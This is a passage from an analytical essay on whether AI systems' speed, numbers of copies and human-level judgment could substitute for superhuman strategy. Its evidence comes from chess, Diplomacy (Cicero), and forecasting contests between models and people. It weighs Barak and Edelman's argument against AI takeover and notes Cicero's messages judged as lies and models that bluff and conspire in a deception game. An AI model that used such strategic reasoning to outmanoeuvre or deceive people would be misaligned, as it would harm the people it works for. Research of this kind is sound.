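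The paper cites older research on Garry Kasparov, then world champion, who played at a rating of 2750 in ordinary games and 2646 when he took on several strong players at once. One critic of that research noted that such a drop would have put him around 60th in the world. If playing several games at once left him between a quarter and an eighth of his usual time for each, he would have lost between 35 and 52 points each time his thinking time halved. If each doubling of thinking time added the same amount, closing a 400-point gap would take about eight to twelve doublings, and a three-minute move would take roughly ten hours to six days.

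Amodei's figure of 10 to 100 times human speed is 3.3 to 6.6 doublings. At this very rough rate, these would add 115 to 345 points if the gains did not shrink. That would be a big advantage over an equal opponent, since a 200-point lead means scoring 76 percent, but it would not make a decent club player a champion.

Who benefits from extra time matters as much as the average benefit. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) analyzed online games with three minutes per player for the whole game, and found that extra seconds reduced blunders proportionally more for higher-rated players. Among engines, the weaker ones gained the most from extra time. The two findings use different measures, so they may not conflict. But the difference could be real, because a weak engine still searches systematically, whereas a weak human player may spend the extra time on the wrong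 idea. If AI strategists resemble the human players, extra time would help most where judgment is already good and couldn't replace it, which would weaken premise 2.

Time also helps with some decisions much more than others. Vidulich and Tsang describe an experiment in which players had five minutes to find the best move in a position while thinking aloud. The stronger players settled on the first move they had mentioned in 73 percent of the easy positions, but in only 22 percent of the hard ones. Both stronger and weaker players chose better moves after thinking than they had first proposed.

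Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026), in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, examined more than 215,000 moves by professionals in ordinary games and found that slower moves were worse on average. This is probably because players think longest when they are in difficulty. Moves were better when a player had more time left on the clock, which fits the other evidence that more thinking time helps. These are only associations, because thinking times were not assigned at random.

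There are exceptions, too. Magnus Carlsen kept his world title in 2018 by winning three fast tiebreak games with a quarter of the usual thinking time. According to *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws* (2018), he plausibly played better in them than in the twelve slow games before. Three games is a very small sample, though, and his opponent was short of time as well.

### Crowds against champions

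Several champions have played online against a crowd that anyone could join. The crowd votes on each of its moves and plays the one with the most votes, even if that is well short of a majority.

In 1996, Anatoly Karpov easily beat a crowd that chose its moves by vote. So when Microsoft staged a match against Kasparov in 1999, it gave the crowd, known as the World Team, some help. Four strong players aged 14 to 19 each recommended moves, a grandmaster provided commentary, and the voters had a forum to discuss the game. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part, and they had 18 hours to discuss and vote on each move. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. He said he had never put so much effort into any other game.

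Much of the credit for the World Team's play belongs to Irina Krush, the 15-year-old US women's champion. On the tenth turn she found a move that nobody had played in a recorded game, and got another adviser, Elisabeth Pähtz, to recommend it too. It won 53 percent of the vote. Krush then kept a running tree of the analysis and merged the forum's suggestions and refutations into it, and players much stronger than she was began to send her their ideas. Voters followed her advice on every move from the 10th to the 50th, including at least two where the other three advisers had agreed on a different move.

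With seven pieces left in the endgame, the position was a draw, but no one fully understood it, and the advice from the chess programs of 1999 was worthless. On move 54, Krush and others on the forum recommended giving up a pawn. The voters chose that move, which let Kasparov force a win. Étienne Bacrot, another of the advisers, had recommended a queen move that would have held the draw.

On move 58, Krush's recommendation arrived late because of an email mix-up, and a weaker move won the vote by 49 percent to 44. Many on the forum blamed the delay for the defeat, although computer analysis later showed that her move would also have lost. On move 59, a deliberate blunder won the vote, and Microsoft threw out the votes because of ballot stuffing. After the game, Kasparov revealed that he had been reading the forum throughout.

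The World Team had the saving move available but voted for another because so many people trusted the same analysis. Krush's analysis tree kept thousands of amateurs from duplicating one another's work and probably made them much stronger than a simple vote would have. But it also led voters to make the same mistake when the analysis was wrong.

In 2025, Carlsen also played against a crowd, in a game of Freestyle chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorized openings are useless. Chess.com predicted in its notice of the match, *Announcing*, that he would "almost definitely" win. The crowd had 24 hours for each vote and five coaches to explain the position. More than 143,000 people joined, and after six and a half weeks they forced a draw.

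*Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* (TarjeiJS) reports 508,000 votes over 32 moves, or around 16,000 a move, so only about one member in nine voted on a typical turn. The crowd nearly lost on the fifth move, when a bishop move that would have given away a piece for nothing got 35 percent of the vote and fell 700 votes short of being played. Carlsen thought he was slightly better early on, but said that afterwards his opponents "didn't give me a single chance". One of the coaches said the team's discussions became better organized as the game went on. Players tried to spot moves that might lose the game and to agree in advance on answers to Carlsen's likely replies.

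One draw with Carlsen doesn't show that 143,000 people can equal a world champion. A player rated 200 points below him would expect to score 24 percent against him, much of it probably from draws. Other crowds have lost. Paul reports in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player* that Viswanathan Anand, another former world champion, beat about 70,000 people in 29 days in 2024. Carlsen beat a crowd of Norwegians in 2014.

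Between 2024 and 2025 the crowd doubled, the rules changed to Freestyle, and the champion was a different person. The coaching may have changed too, since *Announcing Your Coaches For Magnus Carlsen Vs. The World* promised regular analysis in a style closer to 1999. Some voters may have consulted engines at home. With so many differences, we can't tell from the matches how much the extra 70,000 people contributed. The matches do suggest that a crowd needs someone to check and combine its ideas. A thousand copies voting separately would have no one to do this, so Premise 3 has to allow for it.

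### Imitators that outplay their teachers

A model trained to imitate chess players learns, in effect, how a crowd of them would vote in each position. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed that such a model can play considerably better than the people it imitates.

Researchers trained small language models on records of human games from the website Lichess, limiting each model to games between players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to predict the next character of the written record. Their training data included no pictures of the board, no rules and no judgments of which moves were good. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish at three of its easier settings to get a rating on Glicko-2, a scale similar to Elo. The models limited to games below 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500.

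The result depends on a setting called temperature. A language model gives every possible continuation a probability. At temperature 1 it chooses at random according to those probabilities, so it plays a move about as often as the people in its training data did. At lower temperatures it favors the likelier moves, and near zero it almost always plays its top choice. At temperature T, each probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/T).

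Suppose that in some position 40 percent of players find the best move and 10 percent make each of six different mistakes. A model that imitates them plays the best move 40 percent of the time at temperature 1, 98 percent of the time at temperature 0.25, and practically always near zero. Because the players make different mistakes, the mistakes cancel at low temperature, and the model becomes more reliable than any of the players.

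Averaging removes mistakes that players make independently, but not misconceptions they share. Suppose that in another position 45 percent of players find the best move and 55 percent make the same tempting mistake. The low-temperature model then plays the mistake every time, so it does worse than the people it learned from. Carlsen's opponents came close to this on their fifth move.

Zhang and colleagues proved that in their idealized setting no imitator can beat the best of its teachers at temperature 1, because its score is the average of theirs. Lowering the temperature makes the model act like a majority vote of its teachers, which can beat the best of them. In the experiment, the model trained on players rated below 1000 picked Stockfish's preferred move 30 percent of the time at the lowest temperature, up from 23 percent at temperature 1. Its chance of winning rose by only about two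 percentage points per position on average, but by more than five in some positions. Most of the benefit came from avoiding blunders at a few important moments.

The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its data lacked variety. Random slips may explain the gap between a 1000-rated player and a 1500-rated one, but they don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. To check this, they measured how widely players' choices varied in positions that came up more than a hundred times, and found the least variation in the data that went up to 1500. This supports their explanation but doesn't settle it, because the measure leaves out most of the middle game, where nearly every position is unique. Models this small, playing without seeing a board, may also be unable to get much beyond 1500 whatever games they learn from.

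Averaging raised the lowest model's rating by around 450 points, more than the 400-point gap. But most players at that level make elementary mistakes, and the advantage had disappeared by 1500, far below any master's rating. Premise 1 concerns people who are already competent. If competent strategists mostly make mistakes they all learned from the same books and careers, imitating them will reproduce those mistakes.

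This was an early result from three small models, and its theory assumes that a model faces situations like those it trained on. Zhang and colleagues found a similar benefit from low temperatures when language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, but that task did not require planning against an opponent. They also stress that their models only removed errors. The experiment did not show a model finding a solution that a human expert could not have devised.

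AlphaZero surpassed human players and the best earlier chess engines by a different method, learning from games against itself with a reward for winning. This works because a chess program learns the result as soon as each game ends, and strategic decisions outside chess seldom get such quick feedback.

Zhang and colleagues also cite experiments with the board game Go in which a team of different programs outplayed a team of identical ones, even when the identical program was stronger than each member of the mixed team. This matters for copies of one AI model, which are much more like the identical team.

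### What chess leaves out

Chess probably understates the value of speed in one respect. The players take turns, so someone who thinks ten times faster still makes only one move per turn. Companies don't have to wait for their rivals to move, so one that decides faster can sign three suppliers before its rival signs any.

In other ways, chess overstates how well speed, extra copies and human-level judgment can replace superhuman strategy. Both players see the whole board, so they can work out everything they need to know if they think for long enough, whereas a general can't find the enemy's hidden reserves just by thinking longer. Extra copies might help more than extra time in war because they can look in many places, although they would also be easier to notice. Even in chess, Kasparov found it worthwhile to read his opponents' discussions.

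The rules of chess also stay the same. An engine can calculate exactly what each move does, so its forecast of the possible moves stays accurate as it looks further ahead. A forecast of how a law or a market will develop gets less reliable with every step, so the gains from thinking further ahead may run out sooner. Freestyle chess changes the starting position but not how the pieces move. A new regulation or weapon can change both the starting situation and the rules, which makes the past examples an imitator learned from a poorer guide.

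Finally, chess leaves out much of what strategists do, such as persuading opponents, making alliances and judging who will keep a promise. The closest these matches came was Krush's work in winning over the other voters, which engine measurements don't capture. The game Diplomacy is a better test of whether imitation can teach persuasion.

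## Diplomacy: learning to negotiate from human games

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players run the great powers of Europe just before the First World War. Each starts with three or four armies and fleets on a map of 75 provinces, 34 of which are supply centers. The first player to control 18 supply centers wins. There are no dice. Before each turn, the players talk in private and can make promises, but none are binding. Then they all write down their orders and reveal them simultaneously.

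Players bargain mostly over support. Units of equal strength block each other, so an attack usually needs help from a second unit, which may belong to another player. Players therefore need allies, although only one can win outright.

Diplomacy tests persuasion and alliance-building, which chess does not. Two chess players have exactly opposed interests, so a program such as AlphaZero can become very strong just by playing against itself. A Diplomacy player has to work out what six other people want and what they have told one another in private.

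Many games end in a draw or at a time limit. A common rule then gives each player a share of the points equal to the square of their supply center count divided by the sum of all players' squared counts. If the surviving players hold 10, 8, 8, 4 and 4 centers, the leader gets 100/260, or 38 percent. With seven players, the average score is always 14.3 percent.

### How Cicero works

In 2022, Meta introduced Cicero, a program that plays the full game of Diplomacy, including the negotiations. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe how it combines a language model with a planner.

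The language model has 2.7 billion weights, which is very small by today's standards. The developers trained it first on internet text, then on 12.9 million messages people had sent in about 40,000 online games. Imitation alone would have taught it to write like those players, whether or not the message helped. So the developers labeled each message with the moves it implied for the sender and recipient, and trained the model to write messages that fit a given set of moves. During a game, the planner chooses the moves and the language model puts them into words. If the plan is to enter Bulgaria with a neighbor's help, the model writes a message asking the neighbor for support there.

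The planner predicts what every player will do, based on the board and the conversations so far, and then looks for Cicero's best move in response. It repeats this whenever Cicero sends or receives a message. It judges positions using estimates learned from games that Cicero played against itself.

A penalty keeps these predictions close to human play. The planner assumes that each player wants a high score but won't stray far from what people normally do in that position. It gives a way of playing, π, the adjusted score

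U(π) = u(π) − λ × D(π, τ)

where u is the expected score, τ is how an imitation model expects a person to play, D measures how far π departs from τ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the other players' behavior stays fixed, the best π plays each move a with a probability proportional to τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the expected score after that move.

If people in some position attack 20 percent of the time and hold back the other 80 percent, although attacking would gain them two percentage points more, the planner predicts an attack 23 percent of the time with λ at 0.1, 65 percent with λ at 0.01, and almost always with λ at 0.001. Cicero applies a weaker penalty to its own moves than to its predictions about others, so it predicts that people will follow custom but can break with custom itself when that would gain more.

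Finally, filters discard messages that are nonsense, contradict the plan or reveal too much to an enemy.

Diplomacy experts rated messages that a language model wrote for 126 game situations. When the model was given only the conversation, 62 percent of its messages were consistent with the board. Adding the board and the planned moves to its input raised this to 87 percent, and raised the share that the experts thought notably better than an average player's message from 21 to 37 percent.

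### Cicero against people

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who did not know they were playing a program. It scored 25.8 percent on average, compared with 12.4 percent for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

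These results don't show how much the negotiating contributed. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports another 24 games, with two to four people in each and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20 of them, but it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 on average if it had been no better than the people.

Players entered their intended moves before each round of talks, so the researchers could see when a suggestion had changed someone's plan. Cicero's suggestions succeeded 10.9 percent of the time, compared with 21.1 percent for people's suggestions to other people. But Cicero sent almost twice as many messages per seat as people did, so volume may have made up for much of its weaker persuasion, as the substitution argument predicts.

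People also marked 14.4 percent of Cicero's messages as lies, against 7.1 percent of those from other people, although by the researchers' automatic measure Cicero broke its commitments only about half as often as people did. That measure is rough, since about half of the broken commitments it flagged were false alarms. These players knew in advance that a program was taking part and became fairly good at recognizing it, so some may have resisted its suggestions simply because it was a program.

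Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three of the seven copies could send messages. In some games, they replaced the messages with random ones from old games. The best form of real communication gained only 0.2 supply centers over random messages, well within the margin of error. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centers. Messages may matter more in games with human players, but these games suggest that Cicero won mainly through its choice of moves.

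### Imitation, self-play and anchored planning

Cicero came out of several years of research on a version of Diplomacy in which players cannot talk and can signal their intentions only through their moves. That research compared three ways to build a player.

The simplest approach is to imitate people. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested eight programs in games with randomly chosen line-ups. The imitation model scored 7.9 percent, little more than half the average. The score rose to 31.3 percent when a planner searched among the moves the model suggested, and to 32.9 percent when the planner was also penalized for departing from human play.

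Imitation probably falls short because people plan before they move, and the model learns only the move. In Go, imitation models trained on the games of top players have reached only a middling expert level online. In chess, a model trained on fairly strong players matched them only in the fastest games, when they had almost no time to plan. (The models that outplayed their weaker teachers in chess had mostly elementary mistakes to remove.)

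Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, tested how much search helps a program against experts. They invited the top two finishers of the 2017 world championship to look for weaknesses in three programs. In each game, one expert faced six copies of the same program. The experts averaged 39.1 percent against an older imitation model, 22.5 percent against an improved one, and 5.7 percent against the improved model with search added. The experts played the version with search last, so practice should have helped them against it.

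The program SearchBot learned only from human games. It considered a handful of likely moves for each player on the current turn and assumed that everyone would play like a typical human after that. With this method, it ranked 17th of 901 players on a popular Diplomacy website. Looking more than three or four rounds of moves ahead did not improve its play further, which fits the concern that forecasts get less reliable with every step.

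The second approach, self-play, uses no human games. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA this way in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*. In a two-player version of the game, DORA beat top human players, scoring 78 percent over 26 games after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, a single DORA scored only 11 percent against six copies of SearchBot, but a single SearchBot scored just 1.1 percent against six copies of DORA.

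Each program played well with copies of itself because allies need shared conventions. If two allies attack the same province, one has to move in while the other supports, and their orders must match. Either player can take either role, as long as both choose the same arrangement. Self-play produces its own conventions, which need not match human ones. When the researchers trained DORA a second time from a different random start, the two versions also did badly against each other, scoring 3 to 8 percent.

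The third approach combines self-play with the penalty that Cicero later used. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes two versions of a program called Diplodocus, which played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people. The table also shows how the programs did against a mixed pool of other programs.

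| Program | How it learned | Score against programs | Score against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL | Imitation of human games | 6% | Not tested |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% | 13% |
| DNVI | Self-play, starting from an imitation model | 15% | Not tested |
| BRBot | Practice against an imitation model | 18% | 23% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker penalty | 29% | 26% |
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger penalty | 28% | 27% |

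Among the 43 participants with at least five games, the two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third, and DORA ranked 32nd. The scores against people have a standard error of three or four points, so they do not prove that Diplodocus was better than the best humans, or even than BRBot. SL also used an older network, which may explain part of its low score. DNVI started from human play and then drifted away from it, so its result indicates that a program has to stay close to human conventions throughout its training.

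Diplodocus stayed close to human play but still found new ideas. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), an expert player recalls a game in which Diplodocus moved into an Austrian home center early, which human players would often treat as an act of war. It later attacked the Austrian homeland again and finished in a very strong position.

### What human records taught

These experiments are encouraging for premise 1 in one respect. The programs learned from human games how allies coordinate and what people expect of one another, which they could not learn from self-play. SearchBot needed little else to play as well as strong amateurs.

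But imitation alone never reached that level. Much of Cicero's playing strength came from search, which depended on exact rules and practice games that were easy to run, and mergers and wars have neither. If AI strategists also get their strength from search, Cicero's playing strength will be harder to carry over to business or war than its ability to sound human.

These older results come from small, specialized networks that chose a move without reasoning about it first. Current language models write out long chains of reasoning before they act, which may partly substitute for search without requiring exact rules.

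### General-purpose models at the board

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ordinary language models could play the full game without special training. Each model played France 20 times against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. OpenAI's o3 and the Chinese model Kimi-K2 did best, and larger models generally beat smaller ones. Even when given a list of legal moves, the models gave invalid orders 6 to 14 percent of the time.

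The models also tended to leave their units in place, which Duffy and colleagues thought might reflect a lack of Diplomacy strategy in the training data. Instructions to attack raised Devstral-Small's wins from 3 games out of 10 to 9. A model may therefore have learned enough from text to play much better than it does by default, although here people had to supply the strategic advice.

Negotiation may even have held back o3, the best model. Without negotiation, o3 clearly outscored Kimi-K2, but with it the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers suggested that o3's good relations with its neighbors made it less likely to take their territory.

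Other developers have gone back to specialized training. *DipLLM* (2025) adapts an eight-billion-weight language model to the version of Diplomacy without negotiation, using examples that pair orders with estimates of their value. *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) had seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 play a Diplomacy variant set in ancient China, each with a persona based on historical texts.

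Evidence on the newest models comes from a different game, Blood on the Clocktower, in which a secret team has to lie to survive. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had AI models play many matches against each other. The models bluffed and conspired inventively, but their long-term planning was still limited. As in the games of Duffy and colleagues and the games set in China, models faced only other models, so we can't tell from these games where a current model would have finished in Cicero's league.

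### A two-hour game among strangers

Cicero played in a league that allowed five minutes of negotiation per turn, so that a game took no more than two hours. This pace suits a program that can write to six people at once. Bakhtin and colleagues suspected that the time pressure also helped to hide Cicero's mistakes, and expected slower games, with more detailed negotiations, to be harder for it.

The rules also fix what counts as winning, so everyone knows it from the start, whereas a government at war may have to decide what it would accept as a victory.

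The players could not see one another's usernames, so a betrayed ally could not take revenge in the next game. Cicero's planner considered how a message would affect the current turn, but not how it would affect a relationship over the rest of the game. Companies and governments deal with the same partners for decades, and a reputation for keeping promises can be worth more than any single gain. Many copies of one model would probably share a reputation, so one copy's broken promise could make people distrust them all.

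## A forecasting contest between managers and language models

Strategists have to judge which option will turn out best, usually long before anyone can know. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Felipe Csaszar, Aticus Peterson and Daniel Wilde tested this skill by asking people and language models which new technology products would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a website where the public pays for products before they exist. The researchers chose 30 American projects that had launched after the models' training data ended and were still collecting money, so the models could not have read the results.

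### Thirty ventures and 870 comparisons

Everyone made their predictions between October 31 and November 2, 2025, and the researchers archived them publicly before knowing the outcomes. All the forecasters worked from the same summaries of about 500 words, which GPT-5 had written from the project pages. The summaries left out the product's name, the money raised so far and the backers' comments.

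Nineteen models took part. Each model compared the 30 ventures two at a time, writing an analysis of about 300 words and then picking the venture it expected to raise more. It compared every pair twice, once in each order, in case the order affected the choice, for a total of 870 comparisons (30 × 29). Each model's ranking ordered the ventures by number of wins.

The researchers also recruited 346 employed Americans with managerial experience, who each judged three pairs for $7.50 and a chance of a bonus. The study combined their answers into a single ranking, so it tested the managers as a group. Three investors, all current or recent MBA students with experience in fields such as venture capital and investment banking, each ranked all 30 ventures. They worked on camera from printed summaries, without digital help.

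### Measuring a ranking

The main measure was Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, which compares a predicted ranking with the real one. If d is the difference between a venture's predicted and actual place, and n is the number of ventures, then

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one scores −1, and random guessing averages 0. Suppose a forecaster ranks five ventures but swaps the first with the second and the fourth with the fifth. Four ventures are each one place off, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Because the formula squares the differences, one big mistake lowers the score more than several small ones that add up to the same distance.

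The last column of the table converts each correlation into a typical error, the square root of the average d².

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Typical error, in places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% | 6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 | 78% | 7 |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 9 |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 11 |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | 12 |
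| Guessing | 0 | 50% | 12 |

With 30 ventures, a correlation below about 0.31 could easily be luck, so neither the managers nor the weakest investor clearly beat guessing. Gemini clearly beat the managers. Its lead over the best investor is less certain, since a difference that large would appear about 6 percent of the time between two equally good forecasters. Comparing the best of nineteen models with the best of three people also gives the models an advantage, but the nineteen models averaged 0.51, which is higher than the best investor's score.

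The managers did much better when scored on how much money their five favorite ventures raised. Those five raised 85 percent as much as the true top five, while the best investor's five raised only half as much. Two products, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, brought in 78 percent of the top five's money, so the score depends mostly on whether a forecaster picked both. The managers picked both, though they ranked the other ventures poorly. An investor who could back only a few projects would have done better to follow the managers than any of the three trained investors.

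### What the models may have known

Ranking every physical product above everything else would have done almost as well as the best models. The eight most successful ventures were all physical products, and the nine least successful were all apps, websites or software. This ranking has a correlation of about 0.63 with the real outcome, well above any human score. The comparison isn't fair, because the rule comes from hindsight, but it suggests that much of the models' lead could come from knowing that Kickstarter backers prefer physical products.

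A model could easily have learned that fact from years of writing about crowdfunding. This supports premise 1, the claim that models can learn strategic judgment from text. But Kickstarter has a long public record of similar projects with clear results. Someone planning a merger or a war has far fewer precedents, and those precedents are much less alike.

The researchers see signs that the models' foresight draws on reasoning as well as knowledge. Across the nineteen models, foresight rose with scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, but not clearly with scores on a test of broad academic knowledge. This is weak evidence, because many of the models are closely related and the pattern has exceptions. Anthropic's Claude models came near the bottom, and the smallest of three Gemma models beat the largest. Developers had trained many of the models with rewards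 as well as on human text, so it is unclear from the contest how much each kind of training contributed.

Some of the conditions favored the models. Real backers see pictures and videos, which the summaries left out. The investors also had to rank 30 ventures all at once, while each model compared them in pairs and wrote 870 analyses, about 260,000 words in total. At the managers' expected pace of about five minutes a pair, one person would have needed more than 70 hours to do the same. Part of the models' lead over the investors may therefore come from doing more work, as we would expect if the substitution argument is right. Asking a model to rank all the ventures at once would have tested this.

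The researchers repeated the contest with 26 more projects, and the leading models again did well, though their scores were somewhat lower. No people took part in the second contest, so the comparison with human judgment comes only from the first 30 projects.

### Pooling forecasts

Combining Gemini's ranking with the best investor's gave a correlation of 0.67, lower than Gemini's 0.74 on its own. The three best models together scored 0.69. Larger pools of models, people, or both also scored lower than Gemini alone. The only pair that did better was Gemini with GPT-5 Mini, at 0.77, but the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

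Pooling works best when forecasters are about equally good and make different mistakes. In this contest, the people were much weaker than the best model, and related models gave similar answers. Rankings by most of the GPT-5 variants correlated with one another at 0.80 to 0.97. Copies of a single model would probably differ even less, so asking a thousand of them about the same ventures would add little.

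But nobody knew in advance that Gemini would win. Models that did well in the first contest tended to do well in the second, although the order changed considerably. Someone who has to choose a forecaster before the results come in might still prefer a pool, because it avoids relying entirely on one model that turns out to be bad.

Copies could help more by making extra decisions than by voting on the same ones. Suppose every right choice between two ventures gains as much as a wrong one loses. Over a hundred choices, Gemini, with 79 percent accuracy, finishes 58 ahead, the best investor 34 ahead and the weakest only 4 ahead. The best investor could match Gemini by making 1.7 times as many choices, but the weakest would need more than 14 times as many. Making more decisions can therefore compensate for a moderate gap in judgment if there are enough separate opportunities. That may be true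 for a venture fund with hundreds of possible investments, but not for a government making a single decision about whether to go to war.

### Models against superforecasters

Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, set a much higher standard than managers recruited online. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made them famous through his research.

ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares superforecasters with AI systems on two kinds of question. Dataset questions ask how published statistics, such as economic figures or share prices, will change. Market questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. In April 2026 superforecasters still led the closest AI system on market questions by 80.3 points to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). Good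 Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the comparison.

By July that lead had disappeared. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. Overall, the best systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute's earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had projected overall parity for November.

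The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, and the institute adjusts statistically for the different questions. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays the same. The objection is fair, and the institute lists the same problem among its caveats. It planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in the fall of 2026.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the problem by having people and AI systems answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. A 20-point lead means giving the outcome that happened about 22 percent more probability, for example 60 percent instead of 49. A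 0.26-point lead means only about 0.3 percent more, so the two teams were practically level.

Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. Pooling had limits here too, since a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points, far more than the team of ten bots did.

The blogger Scott Alexander concludes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI now equals or beats top human performance on ordinary forecasting questions. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), he had calculated from older figures that parity should in theory be about six months away, but several people in the field told him that those figures underestimated AI's progress.

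*Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) gives an explanation close to the substitution argument. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, thinks AI's judgment is still generally worse than people's. But people often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long. A model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week, which is about 80 times faster, assuming a 40-hour week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He doesn't measure how much this speed contributes, and he has an interest in the technology, but his account fits the recent results.

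### The case for a ceiling on foresight

*AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (Barak and Edelman, 2022) argues that greater intelligence has limited benefits for long-range strategy, because forecasting errors grow the further ahead one looks, until even the most sophisticated method does no better than a simple rule. Complex weather models, for example, help a great deal over the next few days but very little over much longer periods. In business and politics, people also react to one another, which makes events harder to predict.

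They therefore expect AI to be more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive. A ten-year company strategy can't be tested in advance the way an engineer's design can. They also think people would have AI help, so an AI with long-term plans would be competing against people assisted by AI systems that do shorter tasks.

Training is another obstacle. If each step of a plan has probability p of leading to a dead end, the chance of getting through H steps is (1 − p)^H. With a 5 percent risk per step, a system succeeds 60 percent of the time over 10 steps but only 0.6 percent of the time over 100, which leaves it almost no rewards to learn from. Games partly avoid this problem because a program can return to an earlier position and try again.

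Barak and Edelman's evidence about human leaders is weaker. On a Swedish army test of cognitive ability, the average head of a company with at least 250 employees scored at about the 80th percentile, and the average doctor at about the 88th. They reason that if processing information were the key to leadership, chief executives would come from the top 0.1 percent. But companies choose leaders for several qualities at once, which lowers the average on any one of them. We can also learn little from the scores about a mind far outside the human range.

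Tetlock's research provides some support for a limit on how well anyone can forecast years ahead. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* cites his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* for the finding that even seasoned experts often do no better than chance. Barak and Edelman cite his later advice to concentrate on a "Goldilocks zone" of questions, where effort helps most because they are too hard for simple rules but not so hard that even elaborate models fail. The Kickstarter campaigns all closed within about four weeks of the predictions, so the models' success there doesn't contradict such a limit.

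Superforecasters predict better than most experts, but it is less clear how close they are to the limit of how well anyone can forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench, found that none of its 527 forecasters, human or AI, demonstrably beat the market prices they had received with the questions. Market prices already combine many people's information, so there may have been little room to improve on them. The test may also be unable to detect a small advantage, because checking 527 forecasters at once requires a strict standard of proof.

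### What a ceiling would mean for speed and numbers

Barak and Edelman use limited foresight to argue against an AI takeover, but limited foresight also removes a reason to wait for superhuman strategy. If nobody can see much further ahead than a good human forecaster, a system with human-level foresight is already close to the limit. Contests between such strategists would then depend more on other advantages, including speed and numbers.

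Speed would help by shortening the period an AI system has to predict. In the earlier example of a shareholder campaign, the AI system finished in 28 days what took a human team 100, so it had to predict only 28 days ahead. Using the extra speed to think more about the distant future would not help, because the ceiling applies to that too. Extra copies could try several approaches and drop those that failed, which requires less foresight than picking the right one at the start. Both advantages shrink when a plan involves long waits or when a failed attempt alerts the opponent.

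Barak and Edelman's own essay partly supports this view. They suggest that once a computing system passes a certain threshold, its total resources matter more than the complexity of its parts. Similarly, they claim that individual intelligence has not been the main limit on what humanity achieves since the invention of language. If that also holds for AI, many ordinary minds working together could replace superhuman strategy. But human societies made their progress over centuries, with institutions for sharing and checking knowledge. People assisted by AI would also benefit from its speed and numbers.

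### Choosing, persuading and adapting

Forecasting is only one part of strategy. A strategist also has to think of the options, whereas every forecaster in the Kickstarter contest received a fixed list of ventures. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* describes the objection that innovative strategies come from new theories about how a market works, and that patterns in old data may not suggest those theories. The contest could not test this objection because no forecaster had to invent a venture.

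Choosing also requires conditional forecasts. A company considering a price cut needs to know what will happen if it cuts prices and if it doesn't. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought AI had improved but still trailed the best superforecasters. Working out whether an action causes an outcome is even harder, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The institute is studying this with Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game and change one decision.

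A strategist can also change the outcome by changing people's minds. Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence helps much with persuasion, which they compare to trying to talk a dog out of a bone. But a person can offer the dog something it likes better, which requires knowing something about what the dog wants. Governments and companies regularly make such bargains, and a good one can make a forecast come true.

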